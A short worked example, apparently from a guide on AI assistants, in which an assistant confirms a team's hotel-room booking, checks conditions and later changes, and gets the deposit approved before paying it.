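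Suppose an assistant that can e-mail the hotel is following the team's plans for the training day. It flags "Let's take the big room on the twenty-first", to which Tom replies "Yeah" and Priya "Sounds good", as a decision and drafts a full-day booking with a non-refundable deposit of £400. Flags with this score have been right 85% of the time, so booking at once has an expected loss of £60 (15% of £400). Asking the team to confirm would take about £20 worth of their time, so the assistant should ask before booking.

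The assistant first finds the exact wording in the recording. Maya had added "if the trainer can still do it", which the draft left out. Next, the assistant looks for later changes. Nine minutes after the flagged exchange, the team agreed to cut the full day to an afternoon, and the next morning Priya wrote in the team's chat that the trainer was free that afternoon. Maya's condition has therefore been met, but a full-day booking would be wrong. Third, the assistant finds that Lena, who approves every deposit, missed the meeting.

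The assistant writes to all four: "The booking is for the big room on the twenty-first, one to five, with a non-refundable deposit of £400. Lena, do you approve the deposit? Everyone else, please reply yes or say what you would change." Maya and Tom say yes, but Priya points out that the hotel charges only £250 for an afternoon. The assistant corrects the amount and asks everyone again, because the earlier replies were about a different deposit. This time all four say yes. If Lena had not replied, the assistant should have reminded her and left the room unbooked, even if everyone else had agreed.

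It records the final wording, each person's reply and a link to the discussion, and marks the full-day plan as replaced. Then it books the room, because the hotel's deadline falls before the next meeting. The team can still correct the record when it approves the minutes a week later, but by then the deposit is no longer refundable.
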